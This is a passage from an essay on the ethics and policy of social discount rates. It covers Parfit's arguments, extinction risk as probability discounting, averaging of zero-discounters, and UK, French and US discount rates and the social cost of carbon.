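Critics of Dasgupta's calculation point out that it leaves out technological progress, which would make later generations richer without any sacrifice from us. But the table shows that a positive ρ is a clumsy way to reduce saving. With an η of 1, ρ must be 3% to bring saving down to 25%, which gives wellbeing in 100 years a weight of only 0.05. Raising η to 3 brings saving down to 33% without discounting anyone's wellbeing.

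Parfit thought that if we believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, we should say so and plan accordingly, rather than discount the future. A discount rate can lead to bad choices even when no extra sacrifice is involved. If we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later, with the same sacrifice, a high enough discount rate would favor preventing the small one, though a limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to let the large one happen.

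### The chance that nobody will be there

Among the economists and philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed, the most common reason for a positive ρ was the risk that society won't survive to enjoy the benefits. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 years and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Even someone who values all lives equally should multiply future benefits by the chance that people will be around to receive them.

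That is discounting for probability. Parfit used an example about radiation to warn against treating it as discounting for time. At 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The correct figure is nearer 300 million.) Someone might expect a cure by then, which would make the later deaths unlikely. But if the deaths did occur, each would matter as much as a death next year.

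Separating the risk of extinction from other reasons for discounting is useful because disagreements about that risk are factual, so evidence could narrow them. The risk may also change from year to year, and some policies could reduce it, which a fixed discount rate doesn't reflect. The UK Treasury's old allowance of 1% a year for catastrophe would imply that humanity had only a 37% chance of surviving the century if it covered extinction alone. But the Treasury also meant it to cover other events, including ones that would wipe out a project's returns.

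### The standing of the zero-discounters

Averaging people's discount factors lets the most patient people determine how much the far future counts, because the weights everyone else gives it shrink to almost nothing. This looks like rule by a minority, and no one votes for it.

Letting people who don't discount the future decide for a group is easiest to accept when every option costs the same today. Suppose ten people must choose between two equally expensive ways to bury nuclear waste, one of which would leak a little in 200 years and the other a lot in 400. A person who discounts at 3% a year gives damage in 200 years a weight of 0.0025 and damage in 400 years a weight of 0.000006. If nine of the ten discount at that rate, then by their own weights they lose almost nothing by letting the tenth, who doesn't discount at all, make the choice. The tenth may also come closest to representing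 the people who will be alive in 2426.

A long-term project is much harder to accept when the majority has to pay more than they think it is worth. In the earlier example of a project that costs ten people £50 each and returns £1,000 to each one's descendants in 200 years, nine of them value that return at £2.48. Everyone would gain by their own standards if those nine paid £1 each and the zero-discounter paid £491. However, people would then have a reason to pretend to be impatient, and a patient person with little money couldn't pay.

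A principled case for giving zero-discounters special influence would have to show that they are right. If Sidgwick was right that when something happens doesn't matter in itself, ρ should be zero even if only one person in a thousand thinks so, and there is no need to average people's rates. If we are only adding up preferences, zero has no special place, because anyone with a negative rate would eventually outweigh the zero-discounters, just as zero-discounters would outweigh people with positive rates. Researchers who replace negative rates with zero are therefore making an ethical judgement, though it may be a sensible one.

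The zero-discounters in the Global Preference Survey also don't clearly hold Sidgwick and Ramsey's view that all generations matter equally. Their imputed discount rate is zero for money, but someone who cares equally about all generations would usually still discount money in a growing economy.

A small risk of extinction also limits the minority's influence. If everyone allows for a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out, the floor of 0.05 set by a 5% share of zero-discounters drops to 0.018 after 1,000 years and keeps falling.

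### What governments do

No government simply adopts the rates its citizens report. The UK, for example, builds its own from the Ramsey rule. Before the 2026 cut, the Treasury's rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years and fell in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. In 2005, France adopted a rate that falls from 4% to 2% for more distant effects. Both governments justified the decline by uncertainty about the future, as Weitzman originally argued, rather than as a way to combine their citizens' values. According to Millner and Heal, only France has tried out rates that depend on how each project's benefits move with the economy.

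Britain's falling discount rate still gave the far future much less weight than averaging in zero-discounters would. Under the old schedule, a benefit 300 years away had a weight of about 0.0014, some 40 times its weight at a constant 3.5%. If 5% of people were zero-discounters, averaging would give that benefit a weight of at least 0.05, more than 30 times as much.

The United States has changed its rates far more abruptly. In 1972 the White House budget office told agencies to use 10%, which reduces a benefit a century away to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. In 2003 it told them to use 3% for effects on private consumption, based on the real return on government bonds over the previous 30 years, and 7% for effects on business investment. Real bond returns later fell to about 2%, and in 2023 the office cut its main rate to 2% as well.

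The official social cost of carbon rose sharply as a result. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, the Biden administration used $51 in 2021, at a discount rate of 3%, and $190 in 2023, at 2%. One of the models behind the new figure gives $78 at 3% and $183 at 2%, so most of the increase came from the lower rate. The Obama administration's figure had been $42, and the first Trump administration's was $7 or less.

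In January 2025, Executive Order 14154 directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon. This went further than any change to the discount rate, because an analysis that leaves out the damage from carbon emissions treats it as zero, whatever people think about the future. A second order later that month directed the budget office to bring back its 2003 guidance.

Kemp and Van Doren don't think economists should hide the ethical choice behind bond yields or that agencies should ignore the damage. They suggest that voters implicitly chose a high discount rate in the 2024 election, though they admit that an election is a blunt way to settle the matter. By the same reasoning, voters chose a low rate in 2020. Americans' concern for their descendants is unlikely to have changed that much in four years, and it's more likely that they were voting about other things.

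Robinson hoped for something better than elections or quick survey answers, namely public debate that would let people examine their first reactions and revise them. Some of the economists and philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed also wanted an inclusive political process to set the rate. Such a process would need to show people what their choices imply. Kemp and Van Doren offer a useful starting point by running one climate model with nine combinations of ρ and η, which gives these costs in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

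| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1% | 279 | 114 | 88 |
| ρ = 0.5% | 171 | 77 | 59 |
| ρ = 1% | 104 | 51 | 39 |

A legislature that agreed on a ρ of 0.5% would still have to choose between $171 and $59 based on how much it thinks an extra dollar is worth to people richer than we are.
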